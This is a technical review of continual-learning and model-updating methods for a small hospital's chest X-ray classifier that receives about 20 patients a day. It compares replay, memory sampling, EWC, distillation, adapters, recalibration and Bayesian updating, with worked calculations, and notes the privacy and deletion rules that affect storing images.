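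A one-batch window thus cancels the daily swings, but it fails when a batch contains no masses, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The engineer could leave mass out of the calculation that evening, so the batch would not directly lower the mass score. This approach is untested with 20 patients a day. Either way, the network still learns what masses look like from the one or two patients who have them.

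### Storing a balanced sample of past cases

A hospital that is allowed to keep some of its images can mix them into later training, but it has to choose which ones. The usual method, reservoir sampling, fills a fixed-size memory and then stores each new case with a probability equal to the memory size divided by the number of cases seen so far. Each newly stored case replaces a random old one. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) points out that the memory therefore has the same imbalance as the stream, since every patient has the same chance of being in it. With room for 150 X-rays, the hospital would have only seven or eight that show a mass after 1,000 patients.

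Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, changed the rule to keep the classes as equal as possible. Their method, class-balancing reservoir sampling, marks a class as full once it has been the largest in the memory, and the mark is permanent. It works as follows:

1. While the memory has room, store every case.
2. Once the memory is full, check the diagnosis of each new case.
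3. If that diagnosis is not marked as full, store the case in place of a random one from the largest class.
4. If it is marked as full, store the case with a probability of (stored cases with this diagnosis) / (all cases seen so far with this diagnosis), in place of a random stored case with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, discard it.

At the hospital, normal X-rays would be the first class to fill up, and new effusions and masses would gradually replace them. After 1,000 patients, the memory would contain about 50 X-rays of each kind, including nearly every mass seen so far. The method never discards a case from a class too small to fill an equal share of the memory. Within each class, the stored cases are a random sample of all those seen.

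Chrysakis and Moens tested the method on streams in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others. Images arrived ten at a time, and the network took five training steps on each ten, which is close to the hospital's routine. The results are averages over ten streams:

| Image collection | Stored images | Accuracy with ordinary reservoir sampling | Accuracy with class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
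| MNIST (digits) | 500 | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 500 | 64.1% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 54.7% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 28.1% | 40.2% |

Class balancing helped most when the memory was small. On the clothing images, the gain was 13 percentage points with 100 stored images and 2 points with 5,000. All these networks also replayed rare classes more often, but the choice of stored images mattered more than how often each was replayed. With 1,000 stored digits, replaying rare classes more often raised accuracy from 71% to 76% under ordinary reservoir sampling, while class balancing without the extra replay reached 86%.

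The hospital is unlikely to see gains this large. The classes in these streams arrived one after another, so a network that had stored too few examples of an early class received no more of them later, whereas new masses keep arriving at the hospital. The test sets were also roughly balanced, which favors a model that treats rare classes as common.

A balanced memory distorts risk estimates in the same way as resampling. Chrysakis and Moens give the new batch a weight of one divided by the number of classes and give the stored cases the remaining weight. With three diagnoses and a balanced memory, masses would make up 24% of the effective training data instead of 5%. The model would then estimate a 24% risk of a mass for a patient whose X-ray gives no evidence either way. Because the engineer chose this mix, they can largely reverse its effect with the prior-correction formula.

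Later methods refine which examples the memory keeps. *D-CBRS* (2022) accounts for variety within a class, which could keep the memory from filling with near-identical X-rays of one inpatient. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* steers the memory towards a chosen mix of classes instead of equal shares of each. A hospital could use this to have X-rays with masses make up, say, 20% of the memory, which would distort the predicted risks less.

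### Evidence from models that keep updating

The clinical studies of resampling trained each model once, on a complete dataset. In a long series of small batches, extra weight on rare cases might slow the network's forgetting of masses between one case and the next, a benefit those studies could not detect. It might also do more harm by making the network repeatedly overfit the same few patients. Chrysakis and Moens tested a series of updates, but they measured accuracy, not calibration. None of these studies followed a model's predicted risks through hundreds of clinical updates, so the size of the trade-off at the hospital is unknown.

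Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models*, studied a setting closer to the hospital's. In their RealCL scenario, each batch contains a random set of classes in random numbers, and old classes can return at any time. MEMO, a method designed for new classes that arrive in order, was 62.6% accurate on CIFAR-100 in the usual set-up and 45.1% accurate in RealCL. Part of the drop may come from changes the researchers had to make to MEMO, because its procedure for choosing stored images relies on each class arriving all at once.

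Their own method, CLARE, combines a frozen CLIP encoder, a small trainable network and a memory of 2,000 images. It reached about 63% in RealCL with almost no forgetting. The forgetting result is less informative than it seems, because once every class has appeared, their measure of forgetting only tracks changes in overall accuracy. RealCL also has no truly rare classes, because all classes were equally common in the main collections as a whole. When the data was split into 20 batches, each had about 2,500 images, more than the hospital sees in four months.

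Medical studies of imbalance in continual learning mostly examine models that learn new diagnoses. Hao, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Imbalance for Class Incremental Learning in Medical Image Classification*, combined logit adjustment with stored images and outperformed earlier methods on tissue, skin and eye images. The imbalance they corrected arises mainly because the model has all the images of a new disease but only a few stored images of each old one. Yao and Zhang (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Clarity*, added new classes from a small number of images each. They kept common classes from dominating by using a classifier that compares feature vectors only by direction. Their model started from a large set of images of the original classes, which a hospital with no archive doesn't have.

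## Methods for keeping what earlier batches taught

A hospital that wants its network to remember masses doesn't have to store old X-rays. It can instead keep a record of which parameters matter, a copy of the previous model, or a small separate module for each dataset. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, compared many such methods on text. They trained a language model on ten biomedical tasks in turn, such as answering questions about research abstracts and finding drug interactions, with at most 1,000 training examples per task. They repeated the sequence in eight orders and measured the average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end:

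| Method | What it keeps from earlier tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | The latest parameters only | 19–36% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | An importance score for every parameter | 41–56% |
| A-GEM (one gradient constraint) | Five examples per task | 45–59% |
| Generated replay | A model that writes imitation examples | 48–55% |
| Equal penalty on all changes | The previous parameters | 52–70% |
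| Replay | Five examples per task | 58–64% |
| GEM (a gradient constraint per task) | Five examples per task | 67–74% |
| Adapters | A small module per task | 72–73% |
| Joint training | Everything | 75–77% |

Plain fine-tuning reached less than half the accuracy of joint training, and changing only the order of the tasks shifted its result by 17 percentage points.

The ranking doesn't apply directly to the hospital because each of the ten tasks appeared only once, while the hospital's three diagnoses keep recurring, in batches up to fifty times smaller. A method's performance there would depend on how it handles a batch of 20 patients, perhaps one of whom has a mass.

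### Replaying old cases

In experience replay, the engineer mixes stored cases into every training step and adds some of the day's cases to the memory afterwards. Dark experience replay also stores the raw scores that the network gave each case when it entered the memory. A popular version, DER++, minimises

loss on new cases + α × (current scores − stored scores)² + β × loss on stored cases

where α and β are often both 0.5. The middle term stops the network's answers from drifting, which makes sense if the stored answers were good. If the hospital's network starts by guessing, as the one in Naim and colleagues' simulation did, the scores from the first weeks are mostly wrong, and the middle term pulls the network back towards them. The engineer could refresh the stored scores every few weeks or leave the term out.

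Plain replay may be about as accurate as DER++. *Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Ralescu, 2026) trained networks on 100,000 images of nine kinds of colon tissue, introducing three kinds at a time. With 500 stored images and 50 epochs per stage, plain replay reached 95.1% accuracy and DER++ 94.8%, although DER++ forgot less (3.7 percentage points against 7.2). Both methods needed the longer training. After 20 epochs per stage, DER++ averaged 76% with a standard deviation of 28 points over three runs, so at least one run had very low accuracy.

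Replay can also cause overfitting when the memory holds only a few cases of a rare diagnosis. After two days the hospital has seen about two masses. Suppose each training step replays 21 stored cases, seven of each diagnosis. Each of the two masses then appears 3.5 times per step on average, or about 17 times in an evening of five steps. The network can easily memorise those two X-rays, including details such as pacemakers, without learning much about masses. Replaying masses less often reduces this overfitting but also weakens the protection against forgetting.

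Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *ManyDG*, ran an experiment unusually close to the hospital's situation. They trained networks to classify seizure patterns in the brain-wave recordings of 1,000 patients, then added 100 new patients at a time for ten rounds. In every round they also replayed four random samples from each earlier patient, reaching 7,600 samples from 1,900 patients by the last round. They expected all the networks to fail without these samples but give no results for that case, so the experiment doesn't measure how much replay helped.

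Their own method was the most accurate throughout. It tries to remove whatever identifies the individual patient, which is the pacemaker problem in another form. If v is the list of features for a recording and z is the network's estimate of the patient-specific part, the diagnosis depends only on

v − [(v · z) / (z · z)] × z

which is v with everything in the direction of z taken out. The network learns z by comparing two recordings from the same patient. The hospital usually has only one X-ray per patient, so it could use this method only for patients who come back.

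### Choosing stored images by their appearance

An early medical method selected images for variety. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, trained a network to outline parts of the heart on scans from one manufacturer, then fed it a stream in which three other manufacturers gradually appeared. Their memory held 128 images and used a measure of visual style to keep them varied, so nobody had to record which scanner an image came from. The scores below give the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect:

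| Update method | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C | Scanner D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (locked after scanner A) | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| New images only | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Memory with random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Dynamic memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Joint training | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Dynamic memory prevented forgetting, but it was hardly better than the locked model on scanners A and B. Nearly all the benefit of updating came from scanner D. In a second test, on finding lung nodules in CT scans, random replacement had an average score of 0.565, slightly better than basic dynamic memory (0.543) and slightly worse than a version that also balanced the styles (0.574).

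Perkonigg and colleagues point out that a style measure cannot detect a change in the lesions themselves, such as the smaller nodules in their last dataset. At the hospital, one scanner produces images of similar style for normal lungs and lungs with a mass, so diagnosis is a better guide than style to which images to store, as in the class-balanced memories described earlier.

### Generating old cases

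Generative replay replaces the stored images with a second network that produces imitations of them. Each evening the engineer would generate imitation X-rays, label them with the previous model, mix them with the new batch, and update both networks.

*Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (Verma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve methods that store no images, using 108,309 scans of the retina. Normal scans made up 47% of the data and the rarest condition 8%. The networks learned normal scans and one disease first, then a second disease, then a third. A form of generative replay was the most accurate of the twelve, at 62.0%, compared with 90.8% for joint training. On colon tissue, the most accurate was a method that adds parameters for each new group of classes, at 66.8%, compared with 89.3% for joint training.

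Real examples also did better than generated ones in the text benchmark. Five real examples per task gave 58–64%, while generated examples amounting to a tenth of each task's training set gave 48–55%. Verma and colleagues note that generators take a long time to train and can perform poorly on complex images. A generator trained on only one mass also has no evidence of how masses differ. And because the generator is itself a neural network, it can forget masses too.

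### Penalising changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no cases, real or generated. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss on new batch + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the previous batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance score Fᵢ is the squared slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, averaged over earlier cases. A steep slope means that changing the parameter would strongly affect the predictions for those cases.

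This suits recurring diagnoses better than its poor benchmark results suggest. Take the one-parameter model from earlier, in which m estimates the share of patients with a mass and s is the share in tonight's batch. Minimising its loss plus the penalty gives

new m = (s + λF × old m) / (1 + λF)

If λF equals the number of earlier batches, this is exactly the average over all the patients so far. After 50 batches, tonight's share gets a weight of 1/51, and the model forgets nothing. In a large network, EWC only approximates this, because it keeps one score per parameter and leaves out interactions between parameters.

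Importance scores from a small batch are very noisy, though. If the network gives every patient a 5% risk of a mass, a patient without one adds 0.05² to the average for the general level of the mass score, and a patient with one adds 0.95²:

| Masses in the batch of 20 | Importance of the mass score's level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 0.0925 |
| 3 | 0.1375 |

The correct value is 0.0475. After a batch with no masses, the estimate is 19 times too low, so the penalty does little to stop the next batch from changing the mass score. Keeping a running total over many batches, as in a variant called online EWC, removes much of this noise. So does weighting both possible outcomes by their predicted probabilities instead of using the actual label. Neither method can identify which parameters recognise masses until the data include some patients with masses.

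Even 1,000 examples per task may not be enough to give useful importance scores. In all eight orders of the text benchmark, EWC did worse than a simple penalty that treats every parameter as equally important, by 11 percentage points on average. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the gap, but the result gives the hospital little reason to compute importance scores. The simple penalty stored no examples and did almost as well as replay, averaging 59% against 60%.

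Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of only 30% for online EWC on the colon images. In that test, later batches contained no examples of the earlier tissue types, so the new data kept lowering the scores for those types. All three diagnoses keep recurring in the hospital's batches, so this failure is weak evidence against using EWC there.

### Copying the previous model's answers

Distillation uses the previous model as a teacher. In learning without forgetting, the standard version, the engineer first runs the old model on the new X-rays and saves its predictions. The updated network then has to match both the radiologist's labels and those predictions:

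loss = (1 − α) × loss against labels + α × loss against old predictions

Suppose α is 0.5 and a day's batch has no masses. The labels alone would push every patient's mass probability towards 0%. If the old model gave them 5%, the combined target is 2.5%, so the score falls more slowly. Another day's batch has one mass, to which the old model gave a probability of only 10%. The combined target for that patient is 55%, so the network learns less from the only mass in the batch. Distillation reduces the swings caused by uneven batches but also preserves the old model's mistakes.

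It also depends on the new images being relevant to what the old model learned. If no X-ray in the new batch shows a mass, the old model's predictions for that batch carry little information about what masses look like.

The results vary with the kind of change. Distillation reached only 17% in the colon study, where new tissue types kept arriving. Wu and colleagues also cite a study by Lenga and colleagues in which it did well on two chest X-ray collections, apparently because the collections were fairly similar. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) also used two large chest X-ray collections with the same 14 findings. After training on the second, the AUROC on the first dropped by about 0.07 with distillation and 0.13 with EWC. The hospital's batches come from a single department and should be even more alike, which favours distillation, but they are much smaller than these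 two collections, which both contained hundreds of thousands of images.

### Blocking harmful updates

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores old cases but uses them as a check on each update. Let g be the gradient for the new batch and h the gradient for the stored cases. If g · h is zero or positive, a small step that helps the new batch doesn't hurt the stored cases, and the engineer takes it. If g · h is negative, the engineer first removes the harmful part:

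corrected gradient = g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] × h

Suppose a network has two parameters, g is (2, −1) and h is (0, 1). The dot product of g and h is −1, so the corrected gradient is (2, 0). The update still changes the first parameter but no longer changes the second. This formula handles a single constraint, as in A-GEM, a variant of GEM that needs less computation. GEM itself uses a separate constraint for each earlier task and makes the smallest correction that satisfies them all.

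A-GEM checks each update against the average gradient of the stored cases, so it can miss harm to rare diagnoses. If only 5% of those cases are masses, the average mostly reflects normal X-rays, and an update can pass the check while making the network worse at detecting masses. A-GEM did much worse than GEM in the text benchmark, averaging 52% against 71%. The hospital could use one constraint per diagnosis, but a constraint based on two masses would be noisy and might block a good update or allow a bad one.

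With the same five examples per task, GEM also beat replay by about 11 percentage points, possibly because it never trains directly on the stored examples, which makes them harder to memorise. The advantage disappeared when Zeng and colleagues switched to a larger language model of a different design. With that model, GEM's accuracy fell from 69% to 38% in the one task order they tried.

Some newer methods restrict updates without storing past examples. InfLoRA adds a small trainable update for each new dataset and confines it to directions that earlier datasets used little. This works if learning the new data requires changes in different directions. At the hospital, the network needs to improve in much the same directions with every batch, so after enough evening updates the restriction could block the changes it needs most.

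### Adapters and prompts on a frozen network

An adapter is a small trainable module inside a frozen network. Zhu and colleagues add one to each block of an image network:

output = x + MLP(x) + γ × ReLU(x × W_down) × W_up

The first two terms belong to the frozen network, where x is the block's input and MLP is the block's multilayer perceptron. W_down compresses 768 features to 64, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_up expands the result back to 768. γ scales the adapter's contribution. Each adapter has about 98,000 parameters, so adapters for all 12 blocks have about 1.2 million, compared with 86 million in the frozen network.

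Adapters reached 72–73% on the text tasks because each task had its own adapter, which later training did not change. The hospital has only one task. If it trains the same adapter every evening, that adapter can forget like any other network. If it adds a new adapter every evening, after 220 days it has 220 adapters with 260 million extra parameters in total. Each adapter is trained on 20 patients, and there is no obvious way to choose which one to use.

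Choosing the right adapter for each image is difficult even with two large datasets. Kavitha and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of two chest X-ray collections, and a selector to pick one for each new image. The selector's accuracy, averaged over the two collections, was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC on the first collection still fell by only 0.012, perhaps because the two adapters functioned similarly.

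Prompts are trainable lists of numbers that enter a frozen network alongside the image. In L2P, the network compares the image with a key for each prompt and uses the prompts whose keys match best. DualPrompt combines a general prompt with a specialised one for each stage of training. Wu and colleagues compared it with replay on the colon images:

| | DER++ | DualPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.77% | 88.97% |
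| Forgetting (percentage points) | 3.66 | 7.70 |
| Tumour images recognised | 99% | 81% |
| Stored images | 500 | None |
| GPU memory for training | 53 GB | 7.6 GB |
| Training time | 17 hours 44 minutes | 55 minutes |

The gap was six points in average accuracy but about 17 points for tumours. The methods differed in more than their use of replay or prompts. DER++ trained a whole 18-layer network for 50 epochs per stage, while DualPrompt adjusted a large pretrained network for five, which accounts for much of the difference in time. With three runs of each, the difference in average accuracy was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

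Image preparation mattered even more than the choice of method. DER++ averaged 95% when colours were standardised with the colon images' own averages, but 53% with ImageNet's. A hospital with no archive would have to estimate its averages from its first few batches and then keep them fixed, since changing them later would alter every input to the network.

DualPrompt did far worse in other medical tests. Zhu and colleagues measured its final accuracy at 37% on both skin lesions and endoscopy images. Replay methods with 500 stored images reached 43–44% on the skin lesions, whose eight classes were very uneven, and 77–81% on the endoscopy images, whose classes were more balanced. *UniPrompt-CL* had some success with prompts when the diagnoses stayed the same. It shares one pool of prompts across all the layers of the network, adds 20% more prompts for each new dataset and freezes the old ones.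 On three collections of images of diabetic eye disease, it was 2 percentage points more accurate than the best competitor with the same frozen network.

### Storing a summary of each diagnosis

If the encoder is frozen, the hospital can also summarise each diagnosis by the average of its patients' features and their covariance, which describes how the features vary together. Zhu and colleagues draw artificial features from these summaries to retrain the classification head. On the skin lesions, this step alone raised the average accuracy over the stages from 60% to 67%. Their complete method, which also uses adapters, finished at 66.6%.

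The hospital can update both the average and the covariance exactly with each new patient, but only while the encoder and its adapters stay fixed, because any change to them makes the old summaries obsolete.

The method is again weakest for rare diagnoses. The covariance formula divides by the number of patients minus one, so it doesn't work for a diagnosis with only one patient. With 768 features, the covariance table has 295,296 different entries, which 50 masses cannot fully determine. Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, but this doesn't supply the missing information. A simpler summary, such as one covariance shared by all three diagnoses, would be safer at first.

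### Adding examples without changing parameters

In October 2026, *Continual Learning without Continual Training* introduced Latent Concept PFN, which never changes a parameter after its first release. PFN stands for prior-data fitted network, a network trained on a great many small datasets so that it can predict a new case from a handful of labelled examples. Its predictions take three steps:

1. An encoder reduces the new X-ray and every stored X-ray to 16 numbers each.
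2. These numbers and the stored labels form a table with one row per stored case.
3. A frozen network called TabPFN takes the table and gives probabilities for the new case.

The hospital learns from a batch only by adding labelled X-rays to the memory. The order of the batches makes no difference if the stored cases are the same, and if no masses appear for two weeks, the X-rays of earlier masses stay in the memory unchanged.

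The researchers tested it on tuberculosis at four hospitals in turn, storing 16 X-rays with the disease and 16 without from each. The other methods below the first two rows could train on all the images from each hospital, up to 15,000:

| Method | Balanced accuracy at the end | Average change on earlier hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Concept PFN | 74.9% | +0.9 points |
| TabPFN with ImageNet features | 66.8% | +1.2 points |
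| InfLoRA | 81.4% | +4.8 points |
| DER++ | 77.7% | −6.5 points |
| L2P | 64.2% | −12.8 points |

The model reached an impressive 75% accuracy with 128 stored X-rays, but its encoder had already trained on 14,500 chest X-rays, many of them labelled for tuberculosis and all from the same two sources as the first two hospitals in the test. InfLoRA was also more accurate and better at retaining what it had learned.

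Frozen parameters don't guarantee stable predictions either. In a test with handwritten digits, the model stored five examples of each digit. In the worst case, its accuracy on 2s and 3s dropped from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s arrived, mostly because it began to mistake 2s for 7s. Three of the five stored 7s resembled those 2s. A few unusual masses among the hospital's stored examples could change the predictions for many patients in the same way.

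The model also gives zero probability to any diagnosis that is missing from the memory. The hospital's first batch has a 36% chance of containing no mass, and after such a batch the model would rule out masses for every patient. Once the memory holds equal numbers of each diagnosis, the model instead overstates the risk of rare ones, which the hospital would need to correct as described in the previous section.

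### How much of this applies to 20 patients a day

Most of these experiments used hundreds or thousands of images per stage, with a clear boundary between stages. Old classes disappear completely in such tests, which makes EWC and distillation look worse than they might be at the hospital. Each stage also has its own task, which makes separate adapters look better than they might be there. Lee and Storkey's replay experiment is more relevant because every batch contained all the classes. In that experiment, replay from 2,000 stored photographs still fell well short of joint training.

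Because the hospital sees few patients, a memory of 2,000 X-rays would hold every patient from its first 100 days. During that time, replay could draw on the complete record, and the hospital would not have to choose which cases to keep. If it can lawfully store 500 images, it may often be able to store 4,400, and it can then consider retraining on all of them.

If the hospital can store none, a frozen encoder with exact summaries of each diagnosis has the clearest theoretical advantage, because later batches add to those summaries without erasing earlier information. If the hospital also has to tune the encoder, distillation or an equal penalty on all parameter changes would be a reasonable addition. None of the experiments above tested these options on batches of 20 with a diagnosis as rare as masses.

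### Whether a hospital may keep the images

Laws often require hospitals to keep X-rays for years. In Germany, for example, the minimum for an adult's diagnostic X-ray is ten years. Verma and colleagues consider it infeasible to store old patients' images because of privacy and access concerns, but that is too broad a claim for a hospital's own records. The one-year limit in Armstrong and Clifton's example is more plausible for a copy held by an outside developer.

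The harder legal question is usually whether the hospital may use its archive for training. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a specific legal basis for using health data, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards, and limits how long an organisation may keep data for a given purpose. In the United States, the privacy rule under the health-insurance law HIPAA lets a hospital use records without patients' authorisation for its own operations, including quality improvement, but research generally needs authorisation or a waiver. Deleting each batch after training shortens the storage period, but the hospital still needs legal permission to use the images.

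Methods that store no images can also expose patient data. If a diagnosis has only one patient, the average of its features is that patient's features. If it has two, anyone with the average and covariance can calculate both patients' features exactly. For example, if the hospital stores only the average size of its two masses, 3 cm, and the sample variance, 2 cm², the masses must measure 2 cm and 4 cm. A trained decoder can sometimes turn features into a recognisable image. A generator trained on two masses may simply reproduce them, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same two X-rays hundreds of times may have memorised them. The hospital could hold back a diagnosis's summary until it covers, say, 20 patients, but until then it would have no protection against forgetting that diagnosis.

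### When a patient asks for deletion

The GDPR gives patients a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for records that the law requires a hospital to keep and for some research and public-health uses. A patient who withdraws consent to training may therefore be able to have an X-ray removed from the replay memory while it stays in the clinical archive. HIPAA gives patients a right to request corrections but not deletion.

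Removing the X-ray from a replay memory doesn't undo its effect on the parameters. To undo it, the engineer would have to restore the version saved before the patient arrived and repeat every later update without that patient. This requires the images from all the later batches, so a hospital that deletes images every evening for privacy cannot fully remove anyone's influence. It is less clear whether the hospital must remove it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining those data from it is insignificant, and that regulators have to judge this case by case.

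Deletion is much simpler with a frozen encoder. If n patients have a diagnosis and their average features are μ, removing a patient with features f gives

new average = (n × μ − f) / (n − 1)

and a similar formula corrects the covariance. The hospital needs the patient's image, or its stored features, to calculate f. With Latent Concept PFN, the engineer deletes one row from the memory and the patient has no influence on any later prediction. If that row was the only mass, every later patient gets a 0% risk of a mass until the hospital adds another.

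## Recalibrating, retraining from scratch or leaving the model alone

Every method described so far updates the model with each new batch. The hospital could instead lock the network and adjust only its output probabilities, or store its X-rays and train a new network on all of them every few months. Statisticians who maintain clinical risk models order these options by how much of the model each one changes.

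Suppose the hospital summarises each X-ray in 20 measurements, x₁ to x₂₀, and Z₀ is the natural logarithm of the existing model's odds of a mass. The first four steps below come from *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017). The counts for three diagnoses follow *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017).

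| Step | Updated log-odds | Parameters, mass or no mass | Parameters, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Z₀ | 0 | 0 |
| New intercept | a + Z₀ | 1 | 2 |
| New intercept and slope | a + b × Z₀ | 2 | 6 |
| Refitted coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀ | 21 | 42 |
| Full retraining | Output of a new network | Millions | Millions |

An intercept a of 0.69 doubles everyone's odds, so a 5% risk becomes 9.5%. A slope b below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle, which helps if the original model was overfitted. With b at 0.5 and a at zero, an 80% risk becomes 67%. Neither change alters which patient has the higher risk of a mass, so neither improves the AUROC. Full retraining chooses all the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the N stored patients:

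(1/N) × Σ loss(patient i, θ)

### How many patients each step needs

A new intercept makes the average predicted risk equal the share of masses in the sample. As calculated earlier, that share can easily fall anywhere from 0% to 15% in a single batch, and estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 23 batches.

One batch is therefore too small even to estimate a new intercept. It is far too small to refit the coefficients, because a model with 20 measurements and an intercept can generally match any labels on 20 patients, even random ones. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 10 cases of the rarest diagnosis per coefficient, and preferably 20. With 40 coefficients, not counting the intercepts, the hospital would need 400 to 800 masses with that diagnosis, which would take about 400 to 800 days to collect.

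Recalibration can also make predictions worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) recalibrated several models on small local samples in simulations where the true risks were known. One model, built from 500 patients of whom about 10% had the outcome, predicted risks that were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Fitting a new intercept and slope to 100 local patients raised this error to 3.5 points. With 500 local patients, recalibration helped when the original model was poor. It cut the error of a regression built from only 200 patients from 1.9 points to 0.8, but it made most models built from 3,000 patients slightly worse. On real data, recalibrating on 500 patients largely corrected the predictions when the outcome's frequency differed between the original and new populations.

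When a model needs repair, small changes often achieve most of the improvement. Van Calster and colleagues updated a model that sorts early pregnancies of unknown location into three outcomes. The model was developed on data from 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. On 1,422 later patients from the same hospital, the Brier score improved from 0.172 without an update to 0.165 with new intercepts, 0.158 with new slopes as well, and 0.157 with refitted coefficients. At another hospital, refitting also improved the score by only 0.001 more than recalibrating the intercepts and slopes did.

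### Repeated updates after lung transplants

The hospital would have to update its model repeatedly, which is a harder test than updating it once. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) simulated 24 quarterly updates of a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and each updated model made predictions for the next quarter's patients.

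| Strategy | Parameters per update | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter ruined the calibration. A calibration slope of 0.02 means the differences between patients' predicted log-odds were about 50 times too large. In seven of the quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, one of the model's predictors, so those quarters contained no information about that predictor's coefficient. Refitting on eight quarters solved most of this but still did no better than re-estimating only the intercept.

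Recalibration also brought only a modest improvement. Giving every patient the period's average risk of 13% would have scored about 0.115. The locked model did worse than that, and the recalibrated models did only slightly better. Mortality had fallen from 18% in the original data, which is the kind of change a new intercept corrects. At the hospital, collecting 60 masses would take about 60 batches, and even 60 masses were too few to refit 15 parameters safely.

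Recalibration also suits a hospital that must delete its images, because it needs only each patient's predicted probabilities and final diagnosis. These are still health data, but they reveal much less than an X-ray. The network must stay locked while these records accumulate, because predictions from an earlier version are not reliable evidence of the current version's errors.

Leaving a good model alone can also be reasonable for quite a long time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of four models over two and a half years, in which models could remain effective for more than a year after training before gradually declining.

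### Choosing a step by closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a procedure that chooses the size of the update from the data. It compares the fully refitted model with each simpler one, using

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood of refitted model − log-likelihood of simpler model)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct answers. Refitting always raises it on the data used for the refit, so the procedure asks for a larger rise than chance would produce:

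1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the difference is not statistically significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If the difference is not significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If the difference is not significant, use that version; if it is, use the refitted one.

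Running three separate tests at the 5% level would give too many false alarms. Testing in a fixed order keeps the overall false-alarm rate close to 5%, although it was 7–8% in simulations with only five cases per coefficient.

In one example, the procedure worked well for a model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancer. The model was developed on clinical patients, 20% of whom had that type. Among 278 men whose cancers were found through a screening programme, 49% had it, and the model understated the odds about 13-fold. Refitting all seven coefficients produced overfitted predictions, with a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for optimism. The procedure selected a new intercept only, which corrected the predictions without overfitting.

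The procedure was less conservative in other studies. In small samples of children with fever, it kept the original model in 65% of simulations but chose full refitting in 30%. In the lung transplant study, Schnellinger and colleagues found that it kept the current model 12 times and chose refitting five times. Its final Brier score was 0.116 and its calibration slope only 0.12, worse than changing only the intercept every quarter. The procedure limits how often an update happens by mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will predict well after a statistically significant update.

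With one batch of 20, the test has the opposite problem and can detect only a disastrous model. The hospital's refitted model has 42 parameters, so the test statistic would have to exceed 58. The refitted model can match all 20 labels perfectly, so its log-likelihood is close to zero. Even then, an original model that gave every diagnosis a probability of one third would produce a statistic of only 44, and the procedure would keep it. The hospital would have to pool many batches to detect less severe failures.

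### Limiting what one batch can change

Bayesian updating avoids an all-or-nothing choice. It starts from a prior, which is a range of plausible parameter values and how likely each is, and each batch shifts that range by an amount that depends on how much evidence the batch contains. For the share of masses, the simplest version treats the prior as if it were n₀ earlier patients:

new risk = (n₀ × old risk + masses in the batch) / (n₀ + 20)

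| Prior worth | After a batch with no masses | After a batch with three masses |
|---|---|---|
| No patients | 0% | 15% |
| 100 patients | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 patients | 4.9% | 5.2% |

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to intercepts, slopes and other coefficients on top of a locked or changing model. The basic method assumes that the correct adjustment stays the same, so each new batch counts for less as evidence accumulates. A second version allows occasional jumps in the correct adjustment, so it adapts faster to real changes but is more sensitive to chance variation.

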